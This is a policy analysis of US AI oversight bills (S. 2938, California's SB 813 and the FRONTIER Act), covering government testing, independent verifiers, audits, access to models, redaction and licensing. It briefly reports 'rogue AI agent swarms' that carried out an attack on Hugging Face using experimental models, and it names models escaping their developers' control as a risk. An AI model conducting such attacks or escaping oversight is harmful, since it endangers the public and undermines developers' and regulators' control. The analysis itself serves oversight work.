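Reason quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The magazine added that compliance would take time and resources away from keeping America's lead in AI. "Veto" is too strong, since the department could not reject a model. But the bill sets no deadline, so a queue at an understaffed laboratory could hold up a model as effectively as a refusal. Congress could solve this by letting developers go ahead after a fixed period. Trump's June executive order, for example, limits its voluntary review to 30 days.

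The department might well be understaffed. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) noted that the bill provides no new funding. Under the Department of Energy AI Act, the department would have hired and trained at least 500 researchers. S. 2938 would instead take staff and computers away from other work and give the department 90 days to prepare.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) criticized the same program when it reappeared in another senator's draft, arguing that there was no reason to duplicate CAISI, which already had relationships with developers and the national laboratories. That was a fair point in April 2026, but CAISI's later turmoil weakens it. The turmoil is also a reason not to assume that a new federal program would stay healthy. The argument about funding applies wherever Congress puts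 the testers.

The think tank was most worried about theft. It argued that each extra copy of a model's weights gives foreign spies another target, and that the department has a poor record of keeping spies out. It counted 159 successful intrusions at the department between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in the 2020 SolarWinds breach, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons.

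This is a serious objection, and the bill as written does not address it. Still, the record does not show that the department could never hold weights safely. The SolarWinds example involved business networks, and the department could keep weights on isolated, classified machines. AI companies also have security failures, as the think tank acknowledged. The simplest remedy would be to leave the weights with the developer whenever possible and let government testers use the model there. The current text allows the Secretary to do that, and an amendment could require it except for tests that can't be done any other way.

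The Foundation for American Innovation also compared the arrangement to an "FDA for AI models", after the agency that approves new drugs. It argued that the creation of CAISI had settled the question in favor of voluntary testing, but an administration's choice for one agency does not bind Congress. The drug comparison is also inexact, because a drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective, while a developer under S. 2938 only has to cooperate with testing. The critics have a stronger argument that the bill could lead to licensing, because the Secretary's plan, due to Congress within a year, must recommend licensing requirements.

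Some people who want more oversight doubt that testing before release is enough. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted by Biometric Update, urged lawmakers to combine it with reports of incidents after release. S. 2938 does not require incident reporting, although California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such a requirement. Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, told Hawley's subcommittee that evaluations should be mandatory during development and internal use as well. The July attack on Hugging Face supports his point, because the agents were running on experimental models inside OpenAI and a test just before release would have come too late.

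### Blackburn's draft and the September letter

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, to which neither sponsor belongs. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the bill, but it made no progress for months. In March 2026 it gained its only other cosponsor, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who sits on the committee and chairs one of its subcommittees.

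Blackburn also copied the program into the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that covers subjects from copyright to chatbots for children. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes the same Department of Energy program, with the same duty to take part and ban on deployment. The draft would also write CAISI into law, so the government would have two testing bodies. The draft is the closest thing to a revision of S. 2938, but according to the Foundation for American Innovation, it adds no money and still requires developers to hand over their weights on request.

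In September 2026, the sponsors cited that summer's agent incidents in a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote on the bill. According to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, the senators wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the damage such systems could do. They added, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." The senators had introduced the bill before the incidents, and it still has the gaps on incident reporting and internal use that the incidents exposed.

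At about the same time, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called on Senate leaders to require independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government. Its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), did not ask for S. 2938 by name. The bill would make examination mandatory, but it sets no standard that a model has to meet.

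Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, and invited him to the hearing on September 30. Altman declined. At the hearing, Blumenthal urged colleagues to support S. 2938, while Hawley focused on making companies liable for what their agents do, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. The next day, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley had introduced a liability bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat.

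Liability and testing can complement each other, because test results would help a court decide whether a developer had been reckless. But Hawley's subcommittee belongs to the Homeland Security committee and could not advance S. 2938. Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz was working on a different bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators had discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That approach would rely on evidence from the company, whereas under S. 2938 the government would run its own tests. Opposition from House leaders and the president made any AI bill harder to pass.

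### Status in December 2026

LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page from June 2026, showed no action since the bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. The bill appears to have gone no further by early December. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before January 3, 2027.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identified three serious frontier AI bills in Congress on December 4: the FRONTIER Act, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, rather than the Department of Energy, and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release, which is the licensing system that critics accused Hawley and Blumenthal of creating. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety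 auditors by December 31.

Hawley and Blumenthal both have terms that run past January, so they could reintroduce their bill. If they do, the power to demand model weights will probably still be both its most distinctive provision and the one that most needs redrafting.

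## Senator McNerney's California bill: approved verifiers without a duty to use them

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, directs California to approve private bodies that can assess AI systems, but it does not require any developer to use one. Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. The bill's first version to address AI, from March 2025, would have protected certified developers from many lawsuits. The final law only lets courts treat an audit as evidence, which gives developers much less reason to seek one.

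### Regulatory markets and the origin of IVOs

The idea of government-approved private verifiers comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to the public. They proposed that government choose the outcomes it wants and license private regulators able to achieve them. The regulators would develop their own methods and compete for customers, and government would check their results and revoke the licenses of those that failed.

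A licensed regulator differs from an auditor hired by a developer. Under the Illinois law, a developer chooses any firm that meets some general conditions, and no agency can strike a bad firm off a list. A licensed regulator that approved a careless test for chemical weapons skills could lose its license and therefore all its customers, which gives it a reason to resist pressure from any one of them.

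Hadfield and Clark proposed requiring AI companies to have a regulator but letting them choose which one. The FRONTIER Act in Congress keeps that requirement, while SB 813 never included it.

Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, sponsored SB 813. In a letter reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it argued that IVOs can update their tests as the technology changes and that verified companies would gain an advantage over competitors. McNerney's office called the approach a "third-way" model in *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*.

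### The 2025 text: certification and protection from lawsuits

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records. On March 26, McNerney replaced the text with a plan for "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), which the Attorney General would designate for three years at a time.

Each applicant had to submit a plan for auditing developers and reducing risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. The Attorney General could reject a plan but not rewrite it. Once designated, an MRO would certify models that met its requirements and withdraw certificates from those that stopped meeting them. It could lose its own status if it misled the state, lost its independence, failed to keep up with changes in the technology, or certified a model that caused significant harm.

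Developers did not have to seek a certificate, but those that obtained one received what the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". For example, a victim of a chemical attack might sue the developer whose model helped the attacker. If an MRO had certified the model at the time of the injury, the developer could defeat the claim even if the victim proved carelessness. The only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct.

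Amendments on May 1 replaced this defense with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim produced evidence otherwise. This presumption helped developers much less than it may appear, because a person who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10 to 0, but the Appropriations Committee held it on May 23, which stopped it for the year. In its analysis, that committee had warned of unknown and possibly significant costs to the Department of Justice and the courts.

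### The 2026 rewrites

McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 without the presumption. The new text renamed the private bodies IVOs and gave a new state commission the power to approve them. IVOs could still certify models, but a certificate no longer had any stated effect in court.

A further rewrite in June created two tiers of standards. Ordinary auditors would check whether a system met the minimum requirements of state law, and IVOs would judge whether it substantially exceeded them. The first tier resembled a compliance audit, and the second was closer to an adequacy assessment.

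The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the commission and its standards would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year. California's Department of Technology complained that the commission's work would overlap with duties under SB 53. In August, amendments removed both the commission and the two tiers, most likely because of the cost.

| Version | Who would approve the private bodies | Effect in court |
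|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Complete defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | New state commission | None stated |
| July 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a new commission's criteria | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Final law | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

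The bill kept its number throughout and is now Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026. Some descriptions of it are out of date. For example, Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reported that the law creates a standards commission.

### How California will approve IVOs

The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, applies to all AI, with no computing threshold or revenue test. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for IVOs, the application requirements, and the procedures for suspending or removing IVOs. The law sets no date for approving the first IVO.

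Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency does not have to write any tests. The agency considers these proposals alongside existing standards from governments, industry and professional bodies. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the Legislature.

In setting its criteria, the agency must at least consider whether an IVO:

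- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the methods behind its assessment;
- has enough technical expertise;
- manages its conflicts of interest;
- is free of control by the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it.

An IVO may accept payment from that company at reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The August 24 text had also ruled out financial dependence, but amendments two days later removed the word "financial" and added the permission to accept fees. An organization that earns most of its income from one developer might therefore qualify, unless the agency's criteria exclude it.

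Free help from a developer raises a similar problem. When METR investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack, it used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided for free. The model it used came from the same family as one involved in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website. A small nonprofit might be unable to do such work without free access, but accepting it makes the nonprofit dependent on the goodwill of the company it is investigating. SB 813 leaves the agency to decide whether such help compromises an IVO's independence.

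### Access, reports and redaction

SB 813 gives IVOs no right of access to a developer's models or records. The contract between the developer and the IVO determines whether the IVO gets the model's weights, a version without safeguards, or only documents. The bill sets no penalty for a developer that withholds records. An IVO can lose its designation for misconduct but faces no fine.

Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarize the IVO's standards and methods and describe changes to the information in its application and changes in governance or funding that affect its independence. It does not have to include findings about AI models. The January 2026 version of the bill would have required combined information on models' capabilities and whether existing safeguards were adequate.

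The redaction rules closely follow SB 53's. An IVO may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive information from these documents, but it must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. These rules cover what the IVO sends the state about itself. They do not require it to keep or publish its assessments of developers. The January version would have required it to keep documents related to its work for ten years.

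The law expressly does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California.

### What an audit is worth in court

If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". In the chemical attack example, the developer could show the jury that it had its model audited, the victim could argue that the audit was superficial or that the developer ignored its warnings, and the jury would decide how much the audit mattered.

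This gives developers little they did not already have. Courts generally admit relevant evidence, and a competent outside audit would often have been relevant to whether a developer took care. The clause also covers any audit that follows an identified standard, whether or not an IVO performed it, so developers gain no special advantage in court by using an approved verifier.

The wording causes other problems. The law defines a "covered AI audit" as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, but it defines IVOs by their expertise in assessing risk. If an IVO tested a model for chemical weapons skills, a court would have to decide whether the test counted as an "audit". The law also refers to standards "identified" under it without explaining how the agency identifies them.

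McNerney dropped the presumption in January, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the evidence clause in July, among amendments that its analysis, *SB 813* (2026), attributes to stakeholder feedback. Opposition from people who represent victims probably contributed to the removal of the presumption. CalMatters lists the Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation as opponents, but the July analysis, written after the bill had stopped limiting lawsuits, lists neither as an opponent.

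There was also a good reason to remove the shield. If an MRO had wrongly certified a dangerous model, the people the model injured would have borne the losses. The state could have revoked the MRO's designation, but that would not have compensated them.

### Can a legal advantage replace a mandate?

The 2025 bill's findings described legal safeguards as an effective way to encourage responsible development. In theory, such safeguards could work without a duty to be audited. Suppose a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $20 million a year. A certificate that prevented half of those losses would be worth up to $10 million a year, so the developer would have good reason to pay for an audit and fix any problems that prevented certification. If an audit were only one piece of evidence and reduced the expected losses by 5%, it would be worth $1 million a year, and only if the results were favorable.

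Even a strong shield would have worked poorly for catastrophic risk, because it is worth little to a company that does not expect to be held liable. A company with $2 billion in assets that causes $50 billion in damage can lose only the $2 billion, so the threat of lawsuits does not make it take the full damage into account. Victims may also struggle to prove that a model made the difference to an attacker who had other sources of information.

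Competition between verifiers is also a problem because developers want the certificate more than the scrutiny, so they may prefer whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy. Hadfield and Clark relied on government to remove lenient regulators, which requires officials who can recognize a poor assessment before anyone is hurt. SB 813 lets the agency remove an IVO but does not require IVOs to send the agency their assessments.

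The main objection to a voluntary system is that the riskiest developers will stay out. A company that suspects its model is dangerous has reason to avoid an audit, especially now that a victim's lawyers could use the findings against it. The developers that volunteer would be the careful ones, which expect a good result and may well have hired outside testers already.

Social pressure might lead some of the others to take part, since a company whose SB 53 reports show no outside evaluation may lose customers to one that used a state-approved IVO. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, similarly warned that the evidence clause could make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation". But this pressure works best on companies that sell to cautious businesses. It would have little effect on a developer whose customers care mostly about price, or one that uses its most dangerous model only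 internally.

Anthropic, one of the law's most prominent supporters, evidently doesn't think incentives are enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a June 2026 essay that third-party testing should be mandatory for the most powerful models and that government should block those that fail. In its letter on SB 813, Anthropic called the bill a "simple but important step" and said more work was needed to ensure that developers are *required* to have safeguards that outsiders evaluate.

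### Supporters, opponents and the governor's signature

The Senate passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026, and the Assembly passed an amended version 67 to 6 on August 30. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the same day, in a vote that LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists as 39 to 0 in its roll call and 37 to 0 in its history of the bill.

By then, the Senate's analysis listed only Anthropic, Fathom and the youth-led AI safety group Encode in support, and only the Business Software Alliance against. Earlier versions had attracted more interest. The Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight agency, supported the June text because it wanted a central body for AI policy. The final law does not create one. OpenAI announced its support a few hours before Newsom signed the bill, according to Gizmodo.

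In a letter against a related bill, AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups had called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked professional standards. SB 813 offered a way to set some, but the Chamber opposed it unless amended and TechNet opposed it outright. They argued that California should follow national and international standards instead of adding its own, and TechNet pointed to different proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. Their concern about duplication is reasonable, and the final law partly addresses it by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable. The Business Software Alliance still considered a state system premature and the checks on IVOs' competence too weak.

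Newsom said recent incidents reinforced the need for "meaningful safeguards" and called for national regulation, according to Gizmodo. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney's office said the law carries out a main recommendation of the working group Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. It does so only partly, because the group wanted assessors without commercial ties to developers, and SB 813 lets developers pay their assessors.

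On the same day, Newsom signed Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The registry is not specific to frontier models, but it could help frontier developers and the public check an auditor's credentials. The June 2026 amendments made SB 813 depend on AB 1405 becoming law, but the August amendments removed that condition.

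SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its first practical use may be in Illinois, where large developers must, starting in 2028, hire auditors with "demonstrated competence." A firm could demonstrate its competence by getting California's approval, if the agency approves any firms in time.

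## The FRONTIER Act: two levels of private audit under federal license

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require the largest AI developers to hire a federally licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. California's SB 813 also provides for approved IVOs but does not require developers to hire them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the federal bill on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A wider group of developers would need only a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. A developer that turned away an IVO or auditor could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, but the bill does not clearly require developers to fix the problems an IVO finds.

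### Who needs an auditor

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the common threshold of 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Every developer above it must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Audits depend on two further tests, both measured over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI spending | Outside examination |
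|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and continuing adequacy assessment |

Developers apply the tests on the first day of each month, so a company can change tiers partway through a year. AI spending includes training, security and evaluation costs, regardless of how the company's accountants classify them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, estimates that the top tier includes roughly five companies.

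The bill's revenue threshold for a large developer averages about $17 million a year, far below the $500 million in the California, New York and Illinois laws, so whether a company qualifies depends mostly on the spending test. A company that earned $20 million a year and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would need an auditor under this bill but not in Illinois. The reverse is true for a company that earned $600 million a year and spent $900 million on AI over three years.

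A developer has to meet both tests to enter a tier. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earns anything and still avoid the top tier. With no revenue, it would also avoid the middle tier and need no auditor. King proposes letting either test suffice for the top tier. The same change would work for the middle tier.

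The tests also include the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, but the bill defines affiliates only by control "through an intermediary". A strict reading would exclude a parent company that owns a developer directly, which the drafters surely did not intend.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, presumably so that the office can't extend its own reach without Congress. Better algorithms reduce the computing that a capable model needs, so King would let the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold too, and would also cover models that score high enough on tests of dangerous capabilities.

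### The compliance audit

A large developer would have to publish a frontier AI framework and retain an auditor within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of qualifying if that is later. As in Illinois, the developer would choose its own auditor, which would not need a license. The same rules on competence, financial interests and pay would apply, and the auditor's report would have the same main contents.

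The federal auditor would check less than the Illinois one. The federal audit covers only whether the developer follows its own framework, while the Illinois audit also covers compliance with the law's rules on transparency reports and false statements. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, but the auditor does not check whether a framework meets them. If those requirements included a numerical threshold for chemical weapons tests and a developer's framework left it out, the auditor could still report full compliance. The Under Secretary would have to find the omission by reviewing the framework.

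### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The IVO assesses whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The assessment covers the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models used only internally.

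The most natural way to apply the definition is to multiply each possible benefit and harm by its probability and compare the totals. For example, suppose an IVO values each life at $10 million and estimates that a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year, but also creates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an engineered pandemic that kills 100 million people. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, or $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 billion a year, and the model fails.

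No existing test can distinguish those two probabilities. Testers can find out whether a model gives accurate instructions and how often its safeguards fail. But the probability of an attack also depends on how many people want to carry one out, how skilled they are, and whether they could succeed without the model.

The benefits are hard to measure too. The bill does not specify whether the developer's profits count, or how to compare money with lives. The developer would supply much of the information about benefits, and it has a reason to overstate them. An IVO would probably hire specialists in weapons and computer security, who have no special skill in estimating a model's value to the economy.

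The definition also favors the developer because it counts all benefits, but counts harm only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Harms from separate incidents are not added together, so a thousand attacks that each killed 20 people would not count.

Second, the test compares total benefits with total risk, regardless of whether the developer could cheaply reduce the risk. If a model had $20 billion in expected benefits and $10 billion in expected harm, it would pass even if a $5 million filter could halve the harm. Under SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, a developer would have struggled to justify leaving that filter out. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO need only recommend what is "necessary" to reach an acceptable level of risk, which this model already meets without the filter.

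The case for the test is that any general-purpose model carries some risk, so a rule that allowed no risk would ban every such model. Regulators also weigh benefits against risks when they approve drugs, though clinical trials let them observe both in the same patients. King praises the bill for leaving technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon become outdated.

An IVO would probably compare a developer's safeguards with those of its competitors rather than estimate benefits and rare harms. The Under Secretary has to set minimum requirements for assessments and could use them to specify how to make those estimates. Otherwise two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and developers could choose whichever IVO used the more favorable assumptions.

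### The two access clauses

Sections 4(c)(1) and 5(e) give the compliance auditor and the IVO, respectively, access to "materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for their work. The sections differ mainly in how far the developer can restrict that access.

| Term | Compliance auditor, section 4(c)(1) | IVO, section 5(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | "timely" | "timely", and "upon request" |
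| Work that justifies access | The yearly audit | "assessments and ongoing monitoring" |
| Reasons for restrictions | Trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security, public safety | Trade secrets and confidential business information |
| Standard that restrictions must meet | None stated | "reasonable" and "narrowly tailored" |
| Restrictions named in the clause | Limits on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials; on-premises review; confidentiality | Confidentiality |
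| Reporting of limits on access | Not expressly required | The IVO must describe any material limitation |

Both clauses grant more access than the Illinois law, which covers only "materials". Examiners could interview staff, and the word "systems" should include the model itself. An examiner could therefore rerun a chemical weapons test instead of relying on the developer's scores, as long as the work reasonably required it. An IVO could easily show that its work required this, but a compliance auditor might find it harder, because test records are often enough to show that a developer followed its framework.

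Neither clause mentions model weights or versions with safeguards removed. Section 9, which lists the kinds of state access rules the bill would override, does mention weights, training data and source code, so a developer could argue that Congress left them out of the access clauses on purpose. The IVO has a good case for testing a version without safeguards, since it can hardly judge how much the safeguards contribute without testing the model both ways. Its case for getting a copy of the weights is weaker, because the developer could let it run most tests on the developer's own servers.

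As in Illinois, a developer could bar the compliance auditor from taking notes and would not have to show that the ban was proportionate. A ban on note-taking by an IVO would have to be narrowly tailored, and it would conflict with the IVO's duty to keep the materials supporting each report for five years. An IVO could still accept on-premises review of material as sensitive as the weights.

Section 5(e) omits the best reasons for restricting access, which are cybersecurity, national security and public safety. A list of prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards is dangerous in the wrong hands whether or not it is a trade secret. A developer would probably call the list confidential business information, but adding the missing reasons and keeping the narrow tailoring requirement would be simpler.

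The bill provides no quick way to settle a dispute over access. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the IVO has access "at any time", but the bill requires only timely access. An IVO that could not get what it needed could describe the problem in its report or refer it to the Attorney General. The compliance auditor's report must state the nature of the information reviewed, so a careful reader might notice a gap, but section 4 gives the auditor no express right to refer a violation.

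### One assessment cycle

The IVO decides how often to report, depending on the risks, but it must do so at least every six months. If it submitted a report on March 1, the deadlines would be:

- **March 1:** The IVO sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
- **March 15:** The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections.
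- **March 22:** The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. It has seven days from the developer's reply, so this date assumes the developer used its full 14 days.
- **March 31:** The developer sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report with the main findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same date it publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report, and sends the redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general.
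- **September 1:** The IVO's next report is due.

The government gets the report on the same day as the developer, so the developer cannot receive the formal report and demand changes before officials see it. But the bill does not forbid the IVO from showing the developer earlier drafts, and auditors commonly share drafts to correct mistakes.

If the March report found that a chemical weapons filter was too weak, the developer would have to respond to the report but might not have to fix the filter. The penalty section covers missed deadlines, denied access and misleading post-assessment reports, but not failure to make the recommended corrections. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Those rules might require developers to fix problems, but the phrase appears among the rules for IVOs and could refer only to an IVO's own failings.

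The public would also get an incomplete account. The developer must publish the IVO's report, but not its own reply or the IVO's opinion of that reply. Readers could learn on March 31 that the filter was weak, but might have to wait for the next report to find out whether the developer had fixed it.

The IVO must also report between cycles if new information undermines an earlier conclusion. If it concluded on June 3 that a new technique defeated the filter and invalidated its earlier approval, it would have to send a supplemental report by June 10. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and the IVO seven more to give its opinion. The developer would have to send both the response and the opinion to the Under Secretary by July 1. The bill does not require anyone to publish these supplemental documents.

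The deadline is shorter if the IVO determines that the model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours, which in this example means by June 6.

The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a safety incident or to check another IVO's findings.

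### Redactions and access to the full reports

The rules for redacting public copies are stricter for IVO reports than for compliance audits. The public version of an IVO report may leave out information "only to the extent reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, personal privacy or the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Section 4 permits redactions from compliance audits for mostly the same reasons but does not include the words "reasonably necessary". Both sections require an explanation of what kind of material is missing and why.

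The phrase "risk-prevention mechanisms" could be a problem because the IVO is assessing those mechanisms. A developer has a good reason to hide the exact rules of a chemical weapons filter, since publishing them would help people get around it, but much less reason to hide a finding that the filter failed in 30% of attempts. The words "reasonably necessary" should keep that figure public in an IVO report, though readers of a compliance audit would have less protection.

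If a redaction in an IVO report seems too broad, the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, can ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary has 30 days to decide and may read the full report in private. Journalists and members of the public cannot start a review. The bill does not specify what happens if the Under Secretary finds a redaction improper, but a developer that refused to republish would probably be violating its duty to publish a properly redacted copy.

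Federal officials would see much more than Illinois officials. The Under Secretary would get each report directly from the IVO, and both the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could demand the unredacted report and its supporting materials.

The bill's clauses on access to compliance audit reports contradict each other. One, carried over from the Illinois model, entitles the Under Secretary and the Attorney General to see a redacted report on request. Another requires a developer that redacts any publication under section 4 to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The second clause appears to cover audit reports, which would fix the most serious weakness of the Illinois law for the Under Secretary, but the Attorney General would still have a clear right only to the redacted version.

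The bill is less clear about whether state attorneys general receive full reports. They can opt in to receive IVO reports, which suggests full copies, but under the publication clause they receive redacted ones, and the clause on unredacted materials does not mention them.

The bill exempts the Under Secretary's copies of IVO reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. The exemption does not cover the unredacted compliance audits, so the government would have to rely on the existing exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information to withhold them. It also does not override state public-records laws, which could apply to copies held by state attorneys general. Developers might therefore resist sending full reports to the states.

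### Licensing and revocation

The Under Secretary would have to issue licensing rules within 180 days of enactment. An applicant would submit a plan describing its proposed tests and methods, how it would recommend corrections and check that developers make them, how it would keep up with new technology, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could convene expert panels on particular risks, such as biological weapons, to advise on licenses.

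To grant a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Independence is difficult because an IVO's clients would all be AI developers. The bill leaves the details to conflict-of-interest rules, including rules on disclosing sources of funding. It does not specify who pays the IVO. Section 4 bans fees that depend on the result for compliance auditors, but section 5 does not itself ban them for IVOs. King hopes that former engineers from the major AI companies will join IVOs, but some will still own shares in those companies.

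The Under Secretary must also find every part of the plan "adequate to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses reach acceptable levels of mitigation. No applicant could meet this condition if it were read strictly, because an IVO can recommend a repair but cannot make the developer carry it out.

The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement", or 90 days after a developer enters the top tier, whichever is later. If Congress enacted the bill on July 1, 2027, and the first license came on March 1, 2028, the existing very large developers would have until March 1, 2029. The delay avoids requiring companies to hire licensed firms before any exist. But the bill sets no deadline for the first license, so a slow or unwilling Under Secretary could postpone the assessments indefinitely. The duty could also begin too early,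 because licensing a single IVO with room for one client would start the one-year period for every developer in the top tier.

The rules must require the Under Secretary to revoke a license on finding that:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work;
- a change has compromised its independence from the AI industry;
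- models it verified have failed to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation;
- new technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has failed to meet its other obligations under section 5.

An IVO can keep its license after a model fails if it identified the problem, recommended adequate corrections, and can show that the developer's inaction caused the failure. This rule gives IVOs a strong reason to document the problems they find, but it might also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

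King argues that competition will reward good verifiers, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But competition could also reward lenient ones, as it could under SB 813. The Under Secretary's power to order a second IVO to repeat an assessment could help expose lenient verifiers.

Doing this well would require expert staff, but the bill provides no money for them. The fees it charges large developers may cover only the cost of a registration system. The Canary Institute's analysis also notes that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term. An Under Secretary who revoked the license of an influential developer's preferred IVO would have little job security.

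The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are.

### Immunity for IVOs

The bill would protect an IVO from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed while licensed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's "willful misconduct", so a business that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO even if the IVO had lied.

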